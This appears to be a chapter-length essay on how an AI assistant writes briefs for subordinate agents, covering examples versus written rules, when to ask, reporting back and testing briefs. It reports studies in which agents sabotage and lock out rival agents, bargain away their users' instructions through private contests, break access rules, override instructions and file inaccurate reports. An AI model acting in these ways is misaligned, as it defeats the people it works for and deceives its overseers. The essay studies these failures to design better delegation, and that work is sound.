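The two did equally well. The top row depends on only about 27 unsafe posts (2.7% of the 1,000 random posts), but the other rows show the same result. Weaker models' results differed more between the two, and the Qwen models did worse with examples than with the policy. Examples also cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, largely because each request had to include so many posts with images, whereas three short cases in a brief would add very little to the cost.

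In an earlier study, examples worked clearly better than written guidelines. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested people and models on decisions for five groups: three Reddit communities deciding which comments to remove, and two sections of the population rating how toxic posts were. Models given past decisions instead of written guidelines were 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate for four of the five groups. People improved by 16.0 to 23.3 points.

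The most likely explanation for the difference is the quality of the written rules. Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words. Chen and Zhang point out that Reddit communities often follow unwritten norms, which appear in past decisions but not in the guidelines. A user's one-sentence rule is more like the Reddit case. The older study also used older models, which may have been worse at applying guidelines than current ones.

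Neither study shows what examples add when the model already has the full rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this with two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice or a probability instead of text. Each model was given the rules alone, the five most similar past decisions alone, or both. One test used Facebook's hate-speech policy, with 41 policy labels and 3,302 sentences. Adding past decisions to the complete rules generally helped Jev pick the exact rule a post had broken. With Laya, past decisions often changed how many violations it reported without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts.

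Results from other fields are just as mixed. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), where models marked errors in texts, removing the detailed guidelines hurt both models tested. Adding five examples helped Llama 3.3 but hurt DeepSeek-R1. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) had models match patients to the right scenario in a clinical guideline. Adding the guideline's written entry rules raised exact agreement from 38.3% to 59.5%, but further additions, including worked examples, did not consistently improve it. Ordinary code that executed the rules reached 79.9%.

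None of these experiments involved delegation, but they suggest that a brief should always include the written rule, since leaving it out tends to hurt results, and should add examples when the rule's wording doesn't show where the user draws the line. If code can decide the question, as with a spending limit, a software check is better than either the rule or examples.

### Cases beside written principles

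AI developers face the same choice on a larger scale. In constitutional AI, they train a model on a list of written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses this method alongside case-based reasoning, in which a model works from past decisions, and compares both with how judges decide. A legal precedent can serve as an example or as a rule. It is also binding, so a judge must sometimes follow a decision he or she disagrees with.

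Chen and Zhang found that the four groups improved significantly only when the chosen precedents determined the outcome, and not when the person deciding could read them and then overrule them. A delegator should therefore tell its subordinates whether they must follow the cases it passes on or may overrule them.

Someone has to check that a past case applies before using it to decide a new one. In Chen and Zhang's method, the person or model first sorts the retrieved cases into "precedent" and "doesn't apply", then bases the decision on the precedents. A case that differs in some critical respect doesn't apply, even if it would lead to the same answer. The approved invoice reply is a precedent for answering a customer who asks about a late fee, but probably not for answering one who asks whether the company has lost her data. Chen and Zhang see cases as a complement to written principles,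 for use where the principles are ambiguous, incomplete or in conflict.

### How examples mislead

Past decisions can sway a model even when it has the written rules and an instruction to apply them. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a policy, a request and three past cases. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update had removed its advertised co-operative mode. He had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only under two hours but allowed discretion beyond that. The three past cases were near-copies of his. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in zero of six tries when those cases ended in "DENY" and in six of six when the same cases ended in "APPROVE".

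Across 65 such close calls, under paraphrases of nine real policies, changing the recorded decisions raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate run, changing the decisions moved approvals by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved new requests 26.2 points less often after cases that clearly deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that a request looks weaker beside strong ones. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators thought the policy allowed, so it wasn't a correction of over-generous decisions. If a brief's only example of a permitted reply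 goes to a customer who has written three times and is owed £900, the subordinate may therefore become more reluctant to answer somebody who wrote once about £9. Labelling the example "permitted" would make the subordinate more willing to answer, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be stronger. A permitted case that only just qualifies is a safer choice.

Models also pick up features of examples that have nothing to do with the rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that models learned to write "Let's think step by step" from worked examples mainly because of the repeated formatting around the phrase. When the researchers masked the line break before it, the effect almost disappeared. Majumdar and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave models the moderated posts most like the one under review. The models flagged far too many posts, often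 as rude, and did worse than with typical examples of each violation. A plausible reason is that every example was a violation, so the models never saw a similar post that was allowed, as they would in an opposite pair.

A single bad example can lead a model to infer the wrong rule. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for, from up to eight examples. Making one example wrong lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. When a model switched to a wrong answer, it had usually adopted the rule from the bad example (81% of the time for Qwen3-4B). The drop in accuracy also depended on the bad example's position in the list. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and had no written rule to rely on.

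Even with a written rule, though, models can follow it less often after many examples of it being broken. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 models an instruction, followed by up to 50 turns in which the assistant had apparently done something else. After 16 contrary turns, Claude Opus 4.6 followed an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase half the time or less. On fuller tasks, such as translating into a particular language, it reached that point after 22. Allowing GPT-5.2 to reason before answering raised its average on the fuller tasks from 57% to 92%. Contrary examples are a particular problem for forks. If the assistant spent Monday emailing customers and the user stated the Friday rule on Tuesday morning, the copied history contains a full day of examples of what the subordinate must not do.

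The delegator's own wording can also act as a contrary example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model that one word meant another, for instance that "letter" meant "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, this raised the average probability of the substitute word in a fitting sentence from 0% to 59%. A single later sentence that used the original word normally, like "The mouse eats crumbs", reversed the model's preference. They tested only Qwen2.5-14B, an older model, and measured only its next-word probabilities. Still, an assistant that has defined "contact" as messages the company starts should avoid later writing "the customers we contacted in our replies".

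The delegator should say whether the exceptions it lists are the only ones. If the brief lists only the robbery, the subordinate may conclude that the list is complete and stay silent when a customer is about to lose all her files. This inference follows a legal principle called negative implication, which He and colleagues used as a reading instruction.

### Choosing two to four examples

The most useful examples are those the subordinate would otherwise get wrong, and a delegator can't find them by asking itself which cases are difficult, since it already knows the answers. It can find out from trial readers, fresh model instances that see only the draft brief:

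1. Write eight to twelve cases that could come up in the work. Include actions that look harmless.
2. Give about five readers the rule and its explanation, without examples. Use more than one model if possible. For each case, ask whether they would go ahead, and let them answer that the rule doesn't settle it.
3. Establish the user's answer to each case, from the conversation or by asking.
4. Drop the cases that every reader got right. Keep those on which readers disagreed, and those on which they agreed but were wrong.
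5. Make a pair from the most disputed case by changing one detail until the user's answer changes.
6. Add one or two of the other cases, then try the examples in a different order on cases you haven't used.

The results might look like this (the votes are invented):

| Case | Readers who would go ahead | The user's answer | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email everyone about new prices | 0 of 5 | No | No, nobody needs it |
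| Reply about a double charge | 2 of 5 | Yes | Yes, in the pair |
| Point out a double charge nobody has noticed | 3 of 5 | No | Yes, in the pair |
| Close a ticket, which sends a survey | 5 of 5 | No | Yes, all five were wrong |
| Post a notice about the leak | 3 of 5 | Not decided | No |

The notice doesn't become an example, however much the readers disagree about it, because the assistant would have to make up the answer.

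People who write instructions for annotators already do roughly this. New annotators often discover in trial rounds that they have misread the guidelines, and *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that the lessons from those rounds should be written into the guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) likewise revises guidelines wherever discrepancies appear. Human teachers also tend to show learners the cases they are unsure about, without being told to. The game in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) had coloured tiles that the learner was unsure about. Once they had stepped on their first coloured tile, players who were demonstrating the task made 87% of their visits to such tiles, compared with 82% for those who were simply playing.

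No experiment has established how many examples a brief should have. Two to four leaves room for one pair and a couple of other cases, and is few enough for the delegator to check every answer against what the user said, which matters given how much damage one wrong answer can do. For the Friday rule, the assistant might write:

> The user's rule is "Do not contact customers until Friday." The user decided these three cases on Tuesday:
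>
> - A customer asked why her invoice showed a charge twice. The user read the draft reply and told me to send it.
> - Another customer had the same double charge but hadn't noticed. The user said to leave him until Friday.
> - Closing a ticket sends the customer a survey. The user said surveys must wait too, so don't close tickets.
>
> I think the first two decisions differ because only the first customer had asked about the charge, but that is my reading. Follow these decisions in cases that match them. They don't cover every case. The user has approved only a reply they had read, so send me your replies as drafts.

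## Saying what the subordinate may decide and when it must ask

The subordinate will soon get a ticket that the three cases in that brief don't cover. For example, a customer might want her invoices sent to her accountant. The accountant isn't a customer, and the user never mentioned accountants. The delegating agent can't decide every such case in advance, but it can specify in the brief who should decide them.

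### Three classes of decision

Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, describes an agent's policies as what it may do, what it may not do and when it must turn to a human. A brief can sort decisions in much the same way:

| Class | What belongs in it | In the support backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Decide and report | Choices that somebody can cheaply reverse | Which fault to diagnose first, how to word a draft |
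| Ask first | Choices where a wrong reading would be expensive | Sending invoices to an accountant, posting on the status page |
| Never do | Acts that the user has ruled out | Emailing customers about new prices before Friday, closing a ticket |

The delegator can approve an "ask first" item itself if its conversation with the user contains the answer. A "never do" item is the user's ban, so only the user can lift it, however sensible the subordinate's request.

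The brief also needs a default for whatever it doesn't list. If an action can't be reversed, the subordinate should ask first. Otherwise, it can usually decide and report what it did. It shouldn't ask about everything, because a delegator that has to rule on all forty tickets gains little by delegating them.

### A test for asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, say that an ideal agent asks when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs. The costs they list are the interruption, the delay and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. A simple version of the test is to ask when

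p × C > q

where p is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, C is the cost of acting on the wrong reading, and q is the cost of the question.

Suppose the subordinate is about to draft forty replies and doesn't know whether the user wants them in English or in each customer's own language. It thinks English is right but sees a 10% chance that it isn't. If it guesses wrong, the user will spend five minutes fixing each draft, or 200 minutes in all, so guessing would take an expected 20 minutes of the user's time. Answering the question would take the user 5 minutes, so the subordinate should ask. If it had only four drafts to write, the expected time would be 2 minutes, and it should choose English and say so in its report.

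The test depends on the answer settling the matter. If only one question in four did so, asking would save an average of 5 minutes instead of 20 and would only break even. The subordinate can interrupt the user less often by raising several doubts in one message.

### Why irreversible acts need a stricter rule

Suppose the subordinate estimates a 1% chance that emailing the accountant is wrong, and that the mistake would lead to 300 minutes of apologies. The expected loss is 3 minutes, so by the same test it should send the email without asking. But the 1% estimate comes from the same agent whose reading is in doubt. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is 30 minutes.

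A subordinate can misjudge the drafts just as badly, but the delegator can have them redone after reading its report. By the time the delegator reads a report about an email, the accountant has already read the email. The subordinate may also greatly underestimate the damage, for example if the invoices turn out to be evidence of the data leak. It should therefore ask before any irreversible act that the brief doesn't clearly permit, even if its calculation favors acting.

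Agents don't seem to apply a stricter rule by themselves when the stakes are high. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, each in 32 wordings. Some wordings placed the job on a contained development system, and others on a shared or live system where a mistake would spread and nobody could reverse it. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the stakes were low and 64.0% when they were high. The models were fairly small or old, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer ones may be more careful.

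The agents did ask more often when they couldn't tell which object the user meant. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object gives an agent a specific question to ask ("Which branch?"), whereas danger alone doesn't. A brief should name the actions a subordinate must ask about first, such as sending, posting, deleting and refunding, because a general warning like "Be careful with anything serious" probably won't do much.

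### Whether agents notice that a rule is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a subordinate will ask when its brief leaves out something important, using 48 computer tasks, five recent models and four agent frameworks. The researchers rewrote each task's instructions so that one part was vague or missing, then judged the work by the full instructions. With the full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to its rules in 98.7%.

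| What was wrong with the instructions | Agent asked something | Completed the task | Kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Vague rules | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Missing rules | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents asked roughly six times as often when the goal was missing as when the rules were. An agent soon gets stuck without a goal, but it can finish the job without the rules, and most agents did. Summaries also seem to lose rules because the agent can carry on without them.

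The 4.7% figure makes the agents look worse than they deserve, because nobody had told them the rules and the researchers had given them access to forbidden tools. The result for vague rules is more worrying, because those agents had a rule they could ask about and still asked in only about one run in seventeen. A subordinate is therefore unlikely to make up for a brief that omits the Friday rule, or to ask what "contact" means when it can choose an interpretation itself.

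### How much the questions help

Good answers to an agent's questions can help it complete many more tasks. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks in three benchmarks and let models question a simulated user. On tasks that required various software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% without asking and 71% when it could ask. This 32-point gain, which GPT-5.2 matched, was the largest in the study. On simulated office work, the gains were only 4 to 7 points. How often models asked varied widely, from 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts at the tool tasks to none of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts at coding tasks.

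*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Each task has three to five gaps, and a model must resolve all of them to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for the missing parts. No other model did better, and on software tasks none got above 10%. Between 26% and 57% of the models' questions were relevant to the gaps, depending on the model and the kind of task.

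The newest models still ask many unhelpful questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on website tasks for simulated users, who put the requests in their own words and often left things out. On tasks that involved an action such as booking or sending, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each asked something in about half of runs. On tasks that only involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. Of the 609 questions from all nine models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. The rest were unrelated to the task's requirements.

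Not all of the 53% were needless. Some users had asked to review the work before the final step, and agents asked in 78% of those cases, mostly to confirm. But requiring an agent to ask more didn't help in a test by Li and colleagues. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, which could be chance. This was partly because of the simulated user's answers. In the main experiment with nine models, 78% of its answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task.

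A delegator answering its subordinate's question may also fill a gap with something plausible, because it knows roughly what the user wants. It should answer only from what the user said and pass any other question on to the user.

A brief can influence how often a subordinate asks questions by saying how disruptive a question would be. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was very busy and the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the user was waiting and 124 when the user was busy. With fewer than half the questions, it still got about two thirds of the improvement from the answers.

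Getting better questions is harder. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with only a prompt to guide them either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They turned to training instead, as did Trinh and colleagues. A delegator can't retrain its subordinate, but it can ask for questions in a form that is hard to keep vague, with the case, the possible readings and what the subordinate will do in the meantime. For example:

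> In ticket 212, a customer wants her invoices sent to her accountant. Does the Friday rule cover the accountant, or only customers? I'll leave the email as a draft until you answer.

### When to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing information at fixed points during a task. The table gives the average chance that an agent succeeded at least once in three tries.

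| What was missing | No answer | Answer after 10% of the work | Answer late in the work | Full instructions from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39, after 70% | 0.80 |
| A rule (coding tasks) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68, after 90% | 0.81 |

An answer about the goal helped nearly as much as full instructions if it came early, but didn't help at all if it came late. Late answers about rules still helped somewhat, though the groups were small. Agents could go back and repair their work in these tasks, whereas an answer about the satisfaction survey is useless once the survey has gone out.

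When agents could ask questions freely, they usually asked too late. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task on average, and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through.

Many doubts appear only once work has begun, so having the subordinate ask everything before it starts, though simpler, would miss them. In an extra test by Trinh and colleagues, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could read only the instructions. The delegating agent should therefore tell the subordinate to ask questions after reading the brief, and again whenever a doubt comes up, before it takes the step that depends on the answer.

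### Where a question can go

A subordinate that is allowed to ask questions also needs a way to ask them. In Claude Code, the main agent has a tool that shows the user a question with a set of possible answers. According to Anthropic, the work then pauses until the user replies. A subordinate with a clean context doesn't get this tool. Some frameworks let a subordinate ask its delegator questions. In one from the developer Vstorm, a subordinate running in the background can stop and wait for an answer while the delegator does other work. The delegator sees the question when it next checks on the task, and can answer it then.

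The framework also affects how often agents ask. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. They suspect that Codex gives the model a tool for asking, which makes it an obvious option.

If the subordinate has no such channel, the delegator should tell it in the brief to finish whatever doesn't depend on the answer, then stop and put the question in its final report. The delegator can answer in a new brief. Each question then takes another round of delegation, so it is worth settling more of the doubtful cases beforehand.

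### If no answer comes

If the subordinate asks and nobody answers, it should leave the act undone, because silence isn't permission. It should save whatever it can (such as a draft), continue with other tickets and list the case in its report.

The brief should add that a ticket left in this state counts as properly handled. Otherwise the subordinate may treat stopping as failure, which is how automatic tests often score it. On the action tasks in Li and colleagues' experiment, 343 runs scored lower than the same model did on the original, complete request. In 138 of those runs, the agent was right to stop, because the user wanted a draft or a review or planned to take the last step themselves.

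Waiting is a bad default when the delay itself causes harm, as in the robbery. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that an agent should sometimes go against an instruction. If the agent finds that an instruction conflicts with its wider purpose, it might propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction to prevent harm. One of her examples is a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic.

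The dog disobeys by standing still, though, while the subordinate would have to disobey by acting, and with much less context than the user has. It may not even know whether the phone number on the account is still the customer's or is now the thief's. A better instruction is to alert the company's fraud team at once. The rule allows this because the fraud team aren't customers, and they may be able to freeze the account. The assistant should also ask the user about emergencies before it delegates, while there is still time for an answer.

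### Who may change a rule

Other agents may also propose changes to a subordinate's instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same model had to move one Python program to a new language. Each was told to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Episodes lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 of them for each model.

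All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, disabling each other's accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down the rival versions. In most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

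A truce is plainly better than sabotage, but in some truces the agents abandoned their users' instructions. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which version ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language. The losers then gave up what their users had told them to do, although no user had agreed to the contest. In many other truces, across the models, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in, which left the decision to someone entitled to make it.

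These agents were equals with no delegator above them, and the researchers had made the conflict unavoidable. But a delegator could create a similar conflict by accident, for instance by telling one subordinate to delete duplicate tickets and another to preserve every ticket for an audit. To prevent misunderstandings and private bargains, a brief should say:

- who else is working on the same material, and on what;
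- that only the user can change or lift the user's rules, and that the delegator must quote the user's words when it passes on a change;
- that subordinates can't release each other from a rule, whether by agreement, majority or contest;
- that if two instructions conflict, the subordinate should stop the work they affect and report the conflict to the delegator.

If two subordinates each conclude that the satisfaction survey is harmless, their agreement is worth reporting, but it doesn't permit either of them to close a ticket.

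In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for acts that nobody intended. This is another reason to state in the brief that the Friday rule takes priority over "resolve as many as you can".

### What the subordinate should report back

A delegator may not be able to tell from the finished work whether its subordinate kept to the rules. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced byte-for-byte identical reports on a website's traffic in twelve runs. It broke the task's access rules in five of those runs, in at least one case by opening secret material.

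Subordinates also leave out difficulties unless the brief asks for them, and some reports are wrong. In PersonaCUABench, among runs that did worse than the same model had on the original request, the final reply didn't match what had happened in 45% of information tasks and 26% of action tasks. The rates were lower for Claude Opus 5.5 (24% and 6%) and GPT-6 Astra (12% and 14%), but higher for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (54% and 39%), which is newer than GPT-6 Astra. When an action task had gone wrong for a reason other than the agent correctly stopping, the simulated users were somewhat happier after an inaccurate reply than after an accurate one (3.47 against 3.13 out of 5), so a reassuring report is no evidence that the work went well.

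The brief should ask for four things: the rules applied, the doubtful cases, the choices made and anything left undone. The subordinate should write "none" where it has nothing to add, because a missing heading might only mean that it forgot. It should also give ticket numbers, so that the delegator can look things up. A report might read:

> I applied the Friday rule, so I sent nothing to customers and closed no tickets. There are 31 replies in the drafts folder. I was unsure about ticket 212, in which a customer wants her invoices sent to her accountant. I asked at 14:10, got no answer and left the email as a draft. I chose to write all drafts in English. I also treated tickets 88 and 140 as the same fault, because both started after Monday's update. I left tickets 19 and 63 undone because they need access to the billing system.

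The assistant can compare the first line with the outbox and the ticket log. If it were also a subordinate, it should copy the doubtful cases and the undone work in full into its own report, because the agent above it would see only that report.

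## Writing and testing a brief: a worked example

Suppose the assistant's first draft of the brief is one sentence: "Clear the support backlog; do not contact customers until Friday." A subordinate could start work from that, but it would have to guess in all five difficult cases. The assistant can improve the brief by adding the user's exact words and their source, then the reason for the rule, two opposite examples, and the limits of what the subordinate may decide.

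Assume that the assistant has asked the user for the reason. The user answered that customers had complained about too many messages, so the company had promised them a quiet week. With all four additions, the brief might read:

> Task: Clear the support backlog.  
> Rule: On Tuesday at 9:10 the user wrote, "Do not contact customers until Friday." Only the user can change this.  
> Reason: Customers complained about too many messages, and the company promised them a quiet week. Use this reason to settle cases the wording leaves open, but not to do anything the wording forbids.  
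> Decided cases: On Tuesday a customer asked why her invoice showed a charge twice. The user read my draft reply and told me to send it. Another customer had the same double charge but hadn't noticed, and the user said to leave him until Friday. I think the decisions depended on who wrote first, but that is my reading. Follow these decisions in matching cases.  
> Your authority: Diagnose faults, look up orders and draft replies for me to check. Don't send anything to current or former customers. Don't close tickets, because closing one sends the customer a survey. Ask me before you post anything in public or write to anyone else outside the company. If somebody is stealing from a customer, alert our fraud team at once, then tell me. If I don't answer a question, leave that action undone and carry on; the ticket still counts as handled. In your report, list the rules you applied, the doubtful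 cases, your choices and anything left undone, with ticket numbers.

### What each addition settles

The table shows how a careful subordinate might act at each stage. These readings are illustrative, not experimental results. "Open" means that two careful subordinates could reasonably do different things. The token counts assume about four tokens for every three English words.

| Case | One sentence | With exact words and source | With the reason | With two examples | With limits of authority |
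|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice question | Open | Open | Doesn't answer (wrong) | Answers | Drafts an answer |
| Notice about the leak | Open | Open | Posts it | Open again | Asks first |
| Satisfaction survey | Open | Open | Holds it back | Holds it back | Closes no tickets |
| Robbery | Open | Open | Stays silent | Stays silent | Alerts the fraud team |
| Former customer | Open | Open | Doesn't write | Doesn't write | Doesn't write |
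| Total tokens | 15 | 35 | 75 | 160 | 300 |

The exact words and their source are worth including because code can check the quotation against the user's message and the subordinate can identify who has to approve a change. They take up about 20 tokens, but they don't settle any of the five cases.

The reason tells the subordinate not to send the survey or the offer to the former customer, since each would be one more unwanted message. (If the rule had come from lawyers, the answers for the survey and the notice would be reversed.) But a subordinate that knows the reason can still get the invoice question wrong. A reply is contact in the ordinary sense, and under the brief, the subordinate can't use the reason to justify something the wording rules out. So a careful subordinate leaves the customer waiting, even though the user has approved such a reply.

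The two examples correct that mistake but create new problems. The man who hadn't noticed his double charge resembles the customer whose account somebody is emptying, because both are losing money without knowing it. The user said to leave the man until Friday, and a subordinate could take that as confirmation that it should stay silent during the theft. The examples also reopen the question of the notice, because the company would be starting the conversation. The assistant should therefore recheck the cases that already seemed settled whenever it adds something to a brief.

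The limits of authority take up nearly half the tokens and cover all five cases, mostly without defining "contact". A subordinate that sends nothing doesn't need to know whether a reply counts as contact or what time on Friday the rule ends. The last paragraph would have been enough on its own for these five cases, but they are an easy test because the assistant wrote the paragraph with them in mind. The brief includes the reason and the examples to help the subordinate with cases the assistant didn't anticipate.

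### How published templates compare

Inkeep's *Handoff Protocol and Procedural Patterns* gives delegators a "handoff packet" with twelve fields to fill in. Eight concern only the task: the objective, why somebody needs it, what is in scope, the target files, required checks, output format, length limit and what "done" means. Two more, the non-goals and the preferred approach, could hold a rule but mostly describe the work. That leaves "Constraints (must / must-not)" for rules and "If blocked, do" for the subordinate's authority.

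A shorter template in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has six parts: the question, the sources, the permitted tools and actions, the return format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The table shows where each template has room for what the assistant wrote about the Friday rule.

| Element of the brief | Twelve-field packet | Six-part template |
|---|---|---|
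| The rule | "Constraints" | Permitted tools and actions |
| The user's exact words and their source | No field | No part |
| The reason for the rule | No field | No part |
| Decided cases | No field | No part |
| What to do when unsure | "If blocked, do" | When to stop and report uncertainty |

Either template would at least prompt a delegator to think about rules, but some software doesn't. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent delegates by filling in a form with fields for an instruction, context, a model and tools. Only the instruction and the model are compulsory, and the context field is for lessons from earlier attempts. The delegator could put the Friday rule in the instruction, but nothing in the form would remind it to do so.

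The templates are better than the assistant's brief at describing the task. The brief doesn't say which tickets to handle, what the user hopes to achieve or when the work is finished. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns against delegating "fix everything", and "Clear the support backlog" is hardly more precise. "Clear" is also an unfortunate verb, since it suggests closing tickets, which the brief forbids. With help from Inkeep's fields, the assistant could replace the first line:

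> Task: Work through the forty tickets in the open queue. The user wants customers to be able to use the product again, so start with the faults that affect the most people. You're done when every ticket has either a diagnosis and a draft reply or a note on what prevented them.

This adds about 65 tokens, and the subordinate no longer has to break a rule to finish the job.

Researchers who grade delegation also concentrate on the task. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested how well models organise teams of subordinates. A judge model read the record of each delegator's actions and gave marks out of 100 for dividing up the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. For delegation, its instructions call for:

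- roles that are specific, necessary and don't overlap;
- subtasks that are concrete, bounded and possible to act on;
- a model that suits each subtask;
- no more subordinates than the task justifies.

The judge gives lower scores for vague roles, such as "help me think", and for subtasks too broad for one subordinate. A person also scored 400 of the records and broadly agreed with the judge, and their delegation scores had a correlation of 0.77.

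By these criteria, the one-sentence brief is too broad and the finished one is fairly good. But the assistant could delete the Friday rule from the finished brief without losing a mark, because neither the criteria nor the list of common mistakes mentions passing on a user's rules. Ding and colleagues' MS-Eval benchmark has the same gap. It scores whether the main agent delegates when it should and picks the right kind of subordinate. A delegator could do well on both benchmarks even if its subordinates broke the Friday rule by emailing every customer on Tuesday.

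### Asking fresh instances

The easiest test is to use trial readers again, as when choosing examples, but this time with the finished brief and fresh instances of the model that will do the work. Each instance should get only one case, so that its earlier answers don't influence later ones.

The cases need detail. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research showing that people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their real behaviour when the description gave less context. Pasting in a whole ticket is therefore better than asking "May you send a survey?", which also reveals that the survey is the problem.

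The original five cases are no longer a fair test, because the brief now answers most of them outright. *ICLWorld* measured how misleading a familiar case can be. Agents watched a video of somebody applying a rule on a computer, then tried the same task with either the same material or new material. The success rate was 29.5 percentage points lower with new material. Nearly all of the fall came from the four weaker models, which had largely been copying what they saw. There was no such fall when the rule came as text, as it does in a brief, but that comparison covered only 13 tasks.

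The assistant can change the details of the five cases while keeping them as difficult. The survey becomes an automatic "your ticket has changed" email, which goes out whenever an agent edits a ticket. The former customer becomes somebody on a free trial. The robbery becomes a case where a customer will lose all her files at midnight unless somebody warns her. The assistant needs the user's answer to each new case before the test, because the instances could all agree on a wrong answer.

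To find out which parts of the brief matter, the assistant can ask again with four versions of it, each lacking one element: the source, the reason, the examples or the limits of authority. It should first run the full brief twice, because answers vary a little even when nothing has changed. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, a study of how agents behave when their owner switches them to another model. They ran each configuration again in a fresh session and ignored any later difference no larger than the one between the two identical runs.

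Removing one element at a time can make a useful element look useless if another has the same effect. The subordinate can infer from either the reason or the limits of authority that it should hold back the survey, so removing one may change nothing, though removing both would change the result. Before cutting an element that looks useless, the assistant should check whether another element made it redundant in the test.

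The results also apply only to the model tested. Kang and colleagues gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant with three memories of resisting pressure. It improved compliance considerably in one model and made a negligible difference in the other two. A brief therefore needs a new test if the framework moves its subordinates to a different model.

### Why a correct answer isn't enough

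If the subordinate answers wrongly, that is a good reason to rewrite the brief, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that it will follow the rule.

The rules in *ICLWorld* were arbitrary; one was to capitalise every word in the notifications to three customers. The researchers asked about the rules in a separate copy of the agent's context, so that answering could not affect the run. On computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of runs. The gap was wider on robot tasks, at 98.0% and 19.6%.

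Not all of these failures were disobedience. In one robot task, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the order in which to load four coloured blocks into a box and began with the right one. The block didn't settle into place, and the agent gave up after several attempts to pick it up again. In the longer computer tasks, the rule governed only one step, so an agent could apply it perfectly and fail at something else. The low success rates therefore show that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee a good result, but they don't measure how often agents choose to break rules they know.

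*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to measuring that choice. It tested 12 open models on office tasks in simulated organisations, such as sending a mailing to a list that included people marked "do not contact". An agent could finish each task only by breaking a rule, so the right course was to do what it could and report the rest. Software checked for violations using only the tool logs, not what the agent wrote.

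| Where the rule was | Ordinary run | Run with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages, and the models differed widely. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%.

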